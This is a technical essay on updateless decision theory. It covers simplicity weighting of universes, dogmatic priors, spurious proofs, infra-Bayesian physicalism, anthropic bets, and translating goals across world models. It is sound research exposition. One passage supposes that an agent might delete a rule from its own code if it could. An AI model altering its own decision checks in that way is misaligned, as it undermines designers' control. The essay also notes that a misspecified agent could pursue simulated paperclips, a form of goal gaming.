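If a goal halves the value of everything at each step, the written discount after a million steps is 2^−1,000,000. But a program can specify the number one million in about 30 bits, so the effective discount is no smaller than roughly 2^−30, or one part in a billion. Kosoy thinks 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies t, falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite total.

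A designer therefore can't make such an agent short-sighted by using a steep discount. Even if the longer program throws away the part containing the agent's decision, it still has to compute that part, so the decision affects what the program prints.

### Whether simplicity should decide

In the comments, Wei Dai questioned whether the Solomonoff measure should decide how much anything matters. He had once proposed a similar idea, that a universe, or a period within it, can matter only as much as the simplicity of its description allows. Yudkowsky had found it suspicious that later events should count for less just because they take more information to locate. Kosoy did not find this suspicious, and argued that without some penalty for distant places, the total utility would be dominated by Boltzmann brains, which are observers formed by random fluctuations.

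Dai agreed that some penalty was necessary but didn't see why it should be this one. A moment 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning of a universe is easy to describe, so it gets far more weight than a typical moment of about the same age. He saw no reason to care more about that moment. He suggested that the measure might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of the multiverse, and not determine how much it should care.

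If the weights add up to 1, at most a thousand universes can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can each have a weight of a millionth or more. Very long programs must therefore get very little weight. But this doesn't determine how quickly the weights fall, and a designer could still give more weight to the longer programs among, say, the first billion.

To support the measure, Kosoy imagined a universal computer that runs on random bits and whose outputs are the universes. Stretches of history that are easy to locate will often appear at the start of an output, so there are more instances of them. Dai replied that this would make sense if reality consisted of infinitely many such computers, but asked how anyone could know that, and which universal computer they would be. Kosoy conceded that it was much easier to say which computer to use on the opposite view, that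 the weights are not separate from the agent's values.

Dai also asked why only the output should count. To print a stretch of history that begins after 3^^^3 seconds, the computer first has to compute those 3^^^3 seconds. If events in that hidden computation matter too, the printed stretch is a small part of the whole. This is a serious problem for the effective discount, which depends on treating the printed part as a complete universe.

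### Universes that no program can compute

The Solomonoff measure gives zero weight to any individual universe that no program can print. Dai thought that a UDT agent should give such universes some weight. One could replace the universal computer with an oracle machine, an imaginary computer that can solve problems no ordinary program can, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will halt. This would include some uncomputable structures, but he did not know how to include all of them.

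Kosoy answered that the agent is itself computable and could never tell that it lived in an uncomputable universe. If it found an alien device that seemed to determine correctly whether any program halts, it could check the answers only where it had a proof, for instance from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. According to Kosoy, the simplest hypothesis would then be that the device gives the answers that ZFC can prove.

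Dai made the example harder by supposing that the device always answers within a fixed time and also gives reasonable answers where ZFC proves nothing. Kosoy would conclude that the device used a stronger theory. Dai objected that any formal theory leaves some cases undecided, whereas this device never fails to answer. Over time the agent could rule out every simple theory, and the oracle hypothesis should become more likely unless its prior probability was zero.

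Kosoy then stated, and offered to prove, that every testable sequence is computable. A sequence x is testable if there is a program that reads any sequence bit by bit and outputs probabilities that approach 1 if the sequence is x and 0 if it is not. This is a good reply to the example of the device, but it concerns what an agent can confirm. A UDT agent doesn't need to confirm that a universe is real before giving it weight, so the result doesn't show that uncomputable universes should get zero weight. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before building this restriction into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it. Kosoy replied that human reasoning has no well-defined set of formal assumptions, so any formal system would lose some of it.

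Dai pointed out that an agent must sometimes act without knowing whether a program will ever halt, for example when deciding whether to search for a fast algorithm that may not exist. Kosoy answered that the agent only needs to know whether the search will succeed by some deadline, because with an upper semicontinuous utility function a later success would not be worth the effort of searching.

### The choice of universal computer

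The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other if its program begins with a suitable prefix. If the prefix is c bits long, switching computers reduces a universe's weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This is fairly harmless for prediction, because the limit on how many mistakes a predictor makes on a computable sequence depends on the sequence's complexity, and changing the computer changes that limit only by a constant.

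An agent that acts has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen universal computer can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take a computable policy π and an ordinary universal prior ξ, and define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero forever. Then mix the two:

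ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This mixture, which Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, is also a universal prior. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure of ν. It expects less than 0.01 from departing from π, so it will keep following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

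It is hard to exclude such computers as unnatural. With ε = 0.01, the bad computer can run any program written for the good one with only 7 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the complexity of π, which is small if π is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter note that requiring short translations only moves the problem to the choice of a reference computer. They also describe Markus Müller's earlier attempt to find natural computers by looking at how easily universal computers simulate one another. It failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

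The construction doesn't rely on updating, so it should work on UDT too, at least if UDT's goal is a similar sum of rewards. Extra exploration can reduce the problem for AIXI, since the agent may depart from π and discover that nothing terrible happens. A UDT agent could make the same discovery, but this would not change how much it cares about the universes where departing from π leads to disaster.

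A commenter on Kosoy's post made a related objection about encodings. Kosoy had said that changing how universes are encoded as bits multiplies their weights by at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the translation. The commenter replied that in prediction such a factor can cause at most K errors, but here it affects utilities, which no evidence can correct. The commenter added that one could even choose an encoding that made the agent take some silly action. Kosoy agreed that the weights depend on the encoding, but said they depend on it no more strongly than on the universal computer.

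### Weights as part of the goal

In the discussion with Dai, Kosoy turned to an alternative view, credited to the LessWrong user Coscott, that only the product of weight and utility is meaningful. Suppose an agent gives universe A a weight of 0.8 and universe B a weight of 0.2, and values a paperclip at 1 in either. It will make the same choices as an agent that gives both universes a weight of 0.5 but values a paperclip at 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. An agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it thinks A is more real or simply cares more about A.

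On this view, changing the universal computer means changing the utility function, and Kosoy regards both choices as equally arbitrary. This answers Dai's question about which computer is the right one, since none is. It also fits UDT, which treated doubt about which universe is real as part of the utility function from the start. But simplicity still has some effect. If the designer may use any bounded utility function, the Solomonoff measure only determines how the product behaves in the long run. If the utility function must also be computable, Kosoy says, places that are easy to describe keep their advantage.

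Treating weights as values leaves open which values to have. A year earlier, in a comment under Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Dai found it just as plausible that people care about universes in some proportion other than the universal prior, which would make that prior a distraction. He guessed that progress would first require understanding better what it means for people to have certain values, given that they don't have built-in utility functions.

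A designer who only wants paperclips can choose any weights that keep the total finite and don't make the agent dogmatic. But if the agent is meant to inherit human preferences, the designer would have to find out how much people care about, say, a universe that is only a Game of Life grid, and most people have probably never formed a preference about that.

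## Finding the agent's copies inside a universe

A UDT agent can choose well only if it knows where in a universe its decision has effects. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that overlooked Omega's prediction routine would assume its decision could not affect the $10,000. It would refuse to pay, even if it had a correct utility function and did not update.

Here, a *copy* of the agent is any part of a world program whose output is determined by the agent's decision, including simulations and predictions of the agent. Dai's toy programs call the agent, S, by name, but in a program that simulates physics, the copies might be a computer running S and a person working out on paper what S will do.

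### Calls to the agent and equivalent code

In Newcomb's problem, box 1 holds $1,000 and box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box 2 alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A reliable predictor has put the million in box 2 only if it expects action 1. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wrote this as a world program in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The program calls the agent twice:

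1. Put $1,000 in box 1.
2. Call the agent to get the prediction. If it returns 2, leave box 2 empty. Otherwise put $1,000,000 in it.
3. Call the agent again to get its choice. If it returns 2, pay out both boxes. Otherwise pay out box 2.

The simplest way to find the copies is to look for calls to the agent, replace all of them with the same number, and run the program. The program pays $1,000,000 if both calls are replaced with 1 and $1,000 if both are replaced with 2, so the agent should return 1.

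This fails if the predictor uses different code. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) considers a predictor that runs a program called agent2, which always returns what the agent returns but doesn't otherwise resemble it. An agent that replaces only the calls to itself will treat the content of box 2 as a fixed amount b. It will compare b with b + 1,000, take both boxes, and get $1,000.

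The obvious fix is to look for all code equivalent to the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, doubt that this is easy, since a copy might be written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they return the same output. In a physical simulation, the agent would also have to separate the algorithms from the physical processes that run them.

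Even a complete list of the agent's copies would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice 20% of the time, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But the opponent isn't a copy, so an agent that looked only for copies would treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed and defect. The same problem arises with anyone who bases a decision on a rough idea of what the agent will do.

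### Searching for proofs instead

Slepnev's own agent has no routine for finding copies. It has the source code of the world program and of itself, and it searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

agent() = a implies world() = u

When the search ends, it takes the highest u it has found and returns the matching a.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can assume that agent() = 1 and follow the program. Step 2 puts the million in box 2 and step 3 pays it out, so world() = 1,000,000. If it assumes that agent() = 2, box 2 stays empty and world() = 1,000. The agent therefore returns 1. Neither proof requires looking at how the agent works. If the predictor runs agent2, the search must first prove that agent2 and the agent return the same number, and the rest of the proof is the same.

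Soares and Fallenstein see this as a major advantage. Whatever form the copies take, a proof about the payment has to account for them, so the designer doesn't have to define what a copy is. Their version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. They test it on a blackmailer who has the agent's source code and predicts it perfectly. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but he will release it only if he expects the agent to pay. The search starts with the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads there, because the blackmailer would foresee the payment and release the virus. It does find a proof that refusing leads there, so the agent refuses.

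In Slepnev's model, the world program returns the utility directly, so the goal is a single fixed number, the kind of goal that attracted Nesov. A designer who wants paperclips still has to write the part of the program that counts them.

It may seem strange that the agent bases its decision on proofs from false premises. If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including that world() is a trillion. Slepnev answers that the agent cannot discover in time that the premise is false. If it proved that it would not return 2, it could then prove an arbitrarily high utility for returning 2. It would therefore return 2, and its axioms would have proved something false.

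### Spurious proofs

That answer depends on how the agent searches for proofs. Suppose it stops at the first proof it finds for each action, and tries world() = 0 first for action 1 and world() = 1,000 first for action 2. Its own proofs can then lead it to take both boxes. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the argument for a world that pays 5 for one action and 10 for another, and the same steps work for Newcomb's problem. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which says that if arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true", it also proves φ.

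1. Suppose there is a proof that agent() = 2.
2. Then there is also a proof that agent() is not 1, and therefore a proof that agent() = 1 implies world() = 0.
3. The agent finds this proof before any other about action 1. For action 2, it finds the correct value of 1,000.
4. Since 1,000 is more than 0, the agent returns 2.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if there is a proof that agent() = 2, then agent() = 2. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

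So the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, without believing anything false. Finding the implication about action 1 leads the agent not to take that action, and the implication is true because the agent doesn't take it. A proof like this, which depends on the action not happening, is called *spurious*.

An agent that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length will also find the correct value of action 1, but Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) points out that the designer can't tell from the world program what length is sufficient. His *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds that spurious proofs can determine the agent's choice by accident. In the world that pays 5 or 10, a long calculation before the payment of 10 makes the genuine proof longer, while the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't need to include the calculation.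 This is worrying for a goal about the material world, since a program that simulates physics consists almost entirely of long calculations.

The 2011 model's remedy, due to Nesov, is to "play chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action, and if they do, it takes that action immediately. Sound axioms therefore can't prove this. They also can't prove two different utilities for one action, because that would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Only the correct values of 1,000,000 and 1,000 remain, and the agent takes box 2 alone. This agent needs a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) removes the need for an oracle. Its agent searches until it has proved a utility for each action and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then checks all proofs shorter than, for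 example, 10^L for one showing that it will not take some action.

Benson-Tilsen showed that for a simple class of agents, only playing chicken or an equivalent search order guarantees the best action. He is not entirely happy with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also doesn't help an agent evaluate other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", even though "Medium" or "High" would have earned more. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so a proof search can conclude that "Medium" would have led to the best outcome. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent.

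Some misleading implications don't come from a proof that the action won't happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. Such a proof would let arithmetic prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. Arithmetic therefore proves that action 1 would pay 0, although the natural answer is 10, since nearly everyone believes arithmetic is consistent.

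Dai's version of UDT uses probabilities instead of proofs, but a commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post showed that it has a similar weakness. In a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, a "mathematical intuition" could assign 99% to "action 1 implies a payment of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payment of 5". The agent would then take action 2, which makes both statements true, so checking the intuition's past statements for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

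### Asking which computations the universe runs

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different approach in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Its hypotheses describe both what computations return and what state the physical world is in. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if a different result would require a different physical state. Suppose a machine works out whether the trillionth digit of π is even and lights a lamp if it is. The universe runs this computation because the lamp depends on the answer. If nothing in the universe depended on the digit, the universe would not run the computation. The agent can locate itself in the same way, by checking whether a universe runs the agent's own program.

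Ordinary probability theory can't support this test. To an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, no state of the world depends on the answer being 4 rather than 5, and the test then counts every universe as running every program. Infra-Bayesianism, the extension of probability theory behind the proposal, lets a hypothesis leave a question open without assigning odds to the answers. The agent then judges each policy by the worst case the hypothesis allows. It also has to leave its own future behaviour open in this way, because otherwise it could not compare policies.

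The goal in this theory is a function of which computations run and what they return. It doesn't refer to physical states, whose description can change from one hypothesis to the next. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a goal in terms of unknown physics, but does have to find computations that stand for paperclips. Running the same computation twice also seems to add nothing, because the goal depends only on whether the universe runs it. Two identical paperclips might then count as one, unless the designer gave each its own computation.

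The original theory also requires *monotonicity*, which means that running an additional computation must never lower utility. It requires this because a hypothesis can establish that some computation is running but can't rule out that others are running too. An agent that prepares for the worst case would therefore have to assume that anything it wanted to prevent was already happening. Under this restriction, a goal can assign +1 to simulating a happy person, but it can't assign −1 to simulating someone in agony. The lowest value it can assign is 0, the same as not running the simulation. This rules out the goal of preventing suffering, though the goal of having more paperclips can still meet the condition.

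In a later comment under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, but she still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains that agent. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a 2025 revision, also treats monotonicity as the theory's biggest limitation and offers new definitions that remove it.

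### Is there a fact about which algorithm something runs?

The bridge transform is meant to identify which computations a physical universe runs. Some philosophers doubt that there is any such fact. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The two run the same algorithm if the foreign country uses the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different algorithms if it uses the sign as we do. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation of these physical processes makes their algorithms the same or different. If he is right, a theory that requires an agent to consider everything running its algorithm has no definite recommendations.

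The worry is older than decision theorists' interest in algorithms. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by a fixed rule. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall contained some pattern of molecular movements with the structure of the word processor WordStar.

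David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. He conceded that this isn't enough for automata with simple states, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet the condition. He therefore required the states to have parts, as a computer's memory does, with each part depending on the others in the right way, and a rock with arbitrary labels has no such structure.

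Chalmers's reply rules out the rocks, but the calculators are a harder case because both really do calculate. A UDT agent doesn't need to know whether the two run the same algorithm. If the addition comes to 5, one display shows 5 and the other shows −5, so both depend on the sum, whatever the minus sign means. Dai allowed for this from the start by including programs that are related to S but not equivalent to it. The proof search also rules out Putnam's rock, because the rock goes through the same physical states whichever action the agent assumes. Only the labels would change, and they aren't part of the execution history.

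This answer depends on how well the agent works out what would follow from each action, and spurious proofs show that it can get this wrong. Real hardware also runs S imperfectly. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat if it thinks too much. If the computer could overheat and return something else, "S returns Y" doesn't imply any particular number of paperclips, and a search for proofs will find nothing useful. The agent then needs probabilities, and Schwarz's objection applies again.

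The objection also still applies to goals about algorithms. If minds are computations, for example, a goal of maximising happy minds depends on which computations the universe runs, whereas a goal of maximising paperclips depends only on the consequences of the agent's decision.

### The cost of naming one place

A goal that refers to one particular agent or place has to specify how to find it. Marcus Hutter studied a closely related problem in prediction. As Leuenberger explains in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2017), Hutter argued that a theory of the universe predicts nothing for an observer unless it also specifies how to find the observer's experiences in that universe. He called this second part *observer localisation* and proposed choosing the theory for which the two parts together are shortest.

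Without the second part, the best theory would be something absurd, such as a very short program that prints every finite string of bits in turn, because its output includes the complete record of anyone's observations. But picking out a record of a million random-looking bits from that output would take about a million bits, so the full description would be no shorter than the record itself. A theory with ordinary laws of physics needs a longer program, but it takes far fewer bits to find the observer.

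Locating an observer in space and time could take only a few hundred bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. Specifying one cubic metre takes log₂(4 × 10^80) ≈ 267.8 bits, and specifying one second takes another 58.6, for a total of about 326 bits, or 41 bytes. A universe with a thousand times the volume would add only about 10 bits. This rough estimate ignores the expansion of the universe, and the program that reads the observer's experiences out of the matter in that cubic metre could be much longer than 326 bits.

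An updateless paperclip maximiser doesn't need an address inside the universe, because its goal covers whole histories and its proofs cover every place where its decision matters. The designer has to specify an address if the goal should refer to a certain factory, or to a certain person whose judgement the agent should follow. The address is short, but the designer has to know it, and has to know that the universe in question has cubic metres and seconds.

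The length of a place's address can also determine how much the place counts. If its weight is proportional to 2^−n, where n is the length of the address, an ordinary region of one cubic metre and one second gets a weight of about 10^−98. Such a small weight is harmless if all the places that matter have addresses of about the same length, because only the ratios between weights affect decisions. Two copies of an agent at such addresses would together count twice as much as one. A copy in a place with an unusually short description would count for far more than either, a feature of the universal prior that Dai found hard to justify.

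### How much each copy counts

Finding every copy still doesn't determine what the agent should do. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one agent on heads and two identical agents, in separate rooms, on tails. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. No agent knows how the coin landed, and identical agents will make the same choice. Armstrong asks what highest price x an agent should pay.

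If the agents care about total welfare, both gains on tails count. The expected value of buying is

½ · 2(1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive up to a price of £2/3. If they care about average welfare and nobody else exists, the two gains on tails average out to one:

½ · (1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = ½ − x

They should then pay no more than £1/2. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent in this position should think the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong doesn't need to settle this, because he uses only the coin's own probability of 1/2 and the agent's goal. His method also works with infinitely many agents if their utilities are bounded.

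A paperclip maximiser that spends its winnings on paperclips belongs with the first group. Two winning coupons buy twice as many paperclips as one, so it should pay up to £2/3. But it has to notice that two copies of it buy coupons on tails. If it overlooked the other copy, it would count one gain against one loss and pay at most £1/2, like an agent that cares about the average. An observer who knew only the price could not tell whether the agent had failed to find its copy or had a different goal.

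The average also depends on who belongs to the population. If there are n other people, the agents gain 2(1 − x)/(n + 2) on average if the coin lands tails and lose x/(n + 1) if it lands heads. The two balance at

x = (2n + 2)/(3n + 4)

This is 1/2 when n = 0, 4/7 with one other person, and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. The agent's bet on a coin in a sealed room therefore depends on how many other people its designer chose to include.

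Selfish agents have two different prices because "selfish" can mean two things when copies exist. Armstrong calls the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. A *physically* selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, so she is indifferent to a loss to Snow White on heads. A *psychologically* selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever agent exists, since that agent has the same mind.

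| What the agent cares about | Value of buying on tails | Value of buying on heads | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, or the total welfare of all copies | 2(1 − x) | −x | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies alone | 1 − x | −x | £1/2 |
| Itself, in the physical sense | 1 − x | −x/2 on average | £2/3 |
| Itself, in the psychological sense | 1 − x | −x | £1/2 |

Neither kind of selfishness fits into Dai's U directly, because U can't refer to "me". The table suggests a partial workaround. A designer who wanted psychologically selfish behaviour could use average welfare instead, and one who wanted physically selfish behaviour could use total welfare, which leads to the same price. But this works only because the coupon affects both copies equally. If only one of two copies could have the better dinner, a selfish copy would want it for itself, but total and average welfare would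 be the same whichever copy got it.

The designer must also decide what counts as a second copy. Suppose that on tails the machine built one computer with every wire doubled, instead of two separate computers. The laws of physics alone might not determine whether that computer contains one agent or two. The answer would affect total welfare but not the total number of paperclips.

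## Recognising a paperclip when the physics is unknown

An agent that has found all its copies still can't count the paperclips in a universe until it knows which patterns in the universe's history are paperclips. Its designer thinks of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds paper together, but the history might contain only field values at every point in space and time.

An *ontology* is the set of basic objects and states in which a model describes the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding, in a new or unknown model of the world, what corresponds to a concept defined in an old one. Suppose the designer has a function u that values descriptions in familiar terms, such as "a drawer with 40 paperclips in it". To value an unfamiliar history E, the agent also needs a translation φ that turns E into a description of that kind:

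U(E) = u(φ(E))

The function u takes one line to write, but φ is hard to define. Hibbard's model-based utilities depend on an assumed algorithm that supplies φ. The tutorial *ontology identification* deals with agents whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways nobody foresaw during development. Such an agent needs a new φ whenever its model changes, and an updateless agent needs one for every world program from the start.

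### A goal about gliders

Kosoy constructs such a goal in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, for an agent that wants gliders. A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The agent lives in the grid and can influence only a region V, its forward light cone. Effects in the Game of Life spread by at most one cell per step, so from a single cell they reach at most (2t + 1)² cells after t steps. Inside this universe, the agent's utility function is

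U(H) = Σ_t β^t · g_t(H)

where H is a history of the grid, g_t(H) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The factor β^t makes later gliders count for less, which keeps the sum finite although V grows forever. If β is 0.9 and V starts from one cell, all the cells that V will ever contain add up to only 7,210 after discounting, and the gliders can't outnumber the cells.

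Kosoy then wants to "release" the agent into the multiverse, so that it looks for the Game of Life wherever it occurs and fills it with gliders. She fixes an encoding f, which matches each possible way of filling in V with exactly one infinite sequence of bits, the form in which she represents universes. Every such sequence x then decodes to some filling of V, written f⁻¹(x), but most fillings break the rules of the game. Under those rules, a live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive only if it has exactly three. The extended utility function is

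U(x) = Σ_t β^t · [g_t(W) − γ · b_t]

Here W is the set of cells in the decoded history that obey the rules, g_t(W) is the number of gliders inside W at time t, b_t is the number of cells in V that break the rules at time t, and γ is a positive constant. If W contains six gliders at some moment, 20 cells in V break the rules, and γ is 0.1, that moment is worth 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 before discounting.

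Restricting the count to W excludes pictures of gliders. If a sequence repeats the same five live cells in the same place, they add nothing to the count, because a real glider would have moved. The penalty makes the agent prefer universes where the rules hold throughout V. In random noise, about half the cells break the rules, so noise has a negative value.

### Where the decoding happens

A commenter under the post argued that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The gliders might exist in software on somebody's computer, and if f has to detect them there, most of the difficulty is in defining f. Otherwise the Solomonoff measure has to yield an explanation of the universe that has several levels, with physics at the bottom and gliders higher up. But the measure gives more weight to short programs, which will probably describe only the physics. Even an explanation with several levels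 might not use the levels that people use.

Kosoy answered that f doesn't have to find anything, because the integral also includes programs that extract what f needs. Suppose a program P prints a description of our universe, in which a computer is running the Game of Life. Applying f⁻¹ directly to this description would produce nonsense. But another program runs P, reads the cell values out of the computer's memory, and prints them in the order that f expects. The integral includes this longer program as a separate universe. If the extra code is d bits long, the longer program's weight is about 2^d times smaller than P's. Kosoy expects d to be small because the physical universe already encodes the cell values in a natural way. When the agent's decision affects what the computer does, it also affects what the longer program prints.

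The objection therefore seems to fail in its original form. The designer can choose a trivial f and doesn't have to write the program that finds the gliders, because the integral already contains every such program. Kosoy illustrates this with three encodings. In the first, 1 means a live cell, in the second, 0 does, and in the third, a cell is live if the number of 1s up to that point in the sequence is odd. The same history becomes three very different bit sequences, but she argues that the agent's actions affect the number of gliders very similarly in each case.

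Kosoy's formula allows the Game of Life to appear in the universe with errors. The commenter also worried that it would have to appear exactly, without even a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the computer, but a flipped bit only makes one cell break the rules at one step. The penalty for this is γ·β^t, and the error may also destroy a glider.

The commenter preferred to give the universal prior a built-in Game of Life simulator. Programs that used the simulator to predict the universe would be shorter, and one could find gliders by looking at how the best predictor used it. However, a predictor can include its own simulator without becoming much longer, and might do so if the universe's version of the game differs slightly from the official one. Making the built-in simulator faster, or having it provide information unavailable elsewhere, could favour predictors that use it, but the commenter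 thought both fixes had serious flaws.

The sequel that Kosoy posted as Squark considers an agent that has discovered a theory of physics, T. The theory may describe universes in one format while the goal expects another. Kosoy bridges the gap with a set of quick conversion programs q, and approximates the expected utility as

C + Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · E_T[U(q(x))]

where |q| is the length of q in bits, E_T is the average over the universes that T allows, and C is a constant that stands for universes where T is false. If T and U both describe the Game of Life but encode it differently, the program that converts one encoding into the other will dominate the agent's choice. Kosoy left for a later post how the terms of a physical theory relate to the world people experience, which is where paperclips are.

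### Every short decoding counts

This method has the drawback that the designer can't choose among the decodings. The agent gives weight to anything that a short program can turn into a Game of Life history. Kosoy accepts this for human preferences too. She thinks people's values concern concepts from an "innate" model of reality, which describes the world mostly in terms of people, their emotions and their interactions. An agent with such values would care about anything with a simple decoding into those concepts, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains. She compares this to Greg Egan's "dust theory", the idea in his fiction that a mind exists wherever some reading of scattered events produces one.

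Accidental patterns therefore count too, but usually for very little. A patch of 100 cells over ten steps has 1,000 chances to break the rules. Random bits obey the rules each time with a probability of about one half, so they obey them throughout with a probability of about 2^−1,000. A program that picked suitable bits out of noise would need about 1,000 extra bits to identify them, whereas one that reads the same patch from a computer's memory needs only the computer's location and the storage format.

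A short program could also search the noise for the first stretch that happens to obey the rules. But in a universe large enough to contain such a stretch, the search succeeds whatever the agent does, so this adds roughly a constant.

Decoders that respond to something irrelevant about the agent are more troublesome. The formula allows a program that simulates our universe, checks whether the agent has raised its left arm, and prints a Game of Life full of gliders if it has and an empty grid if it hasn't. The program that does the opposite is about as long, so their effects should nearly cancel. But if one program is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, and the agent has a small reason to raise or lower its arm.

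Counting gliders inside computers is reasonable, since a glider on a computer is as much a glider as any other. Simulated paperclips should not count, but an agent with a paperclip version of this formula would count them, because a short program can read them out of a computer's memory. If a simulated paperclip took fewer resources to make than a steel one, the agent might fill its computers with simulations and make no steel paperclips. The designer could try to count only paperclips made directly out of the lowest level of physics, but this requires knowing what that level is and what a paperclip looks like there.

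### Translating the states of an old model

A designer could instead write the goal for one familiar model and look for the best match between that model and each of the others. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a method for doing this with small models. Its motivating example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, and its goal is then no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

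His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensory signal that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix T^x contains the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A contains the probabilities of the signals in each state. The old model has matrices T0^x and A0, and the new one has T1^x and A1.

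The translation φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as the inverse of φ, although it needn't be a true inverse. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, whatever labels their states have, and to be a perfect match if the models have the same structure. A computer therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

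Σ_x D(T1^x ‖ ψT0^xφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σ_x D(T0^x ‖ φT1^xψ) + D(A0 ‖ A1ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first term tests the translation by taking a state of the new model, translating it into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back. D is small if this agrees with what the new model predicts directly. The second term checks that the new state and its translation produce the same sensory signals. The other two terms repeat the tests in the opposite direction.

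De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

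| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

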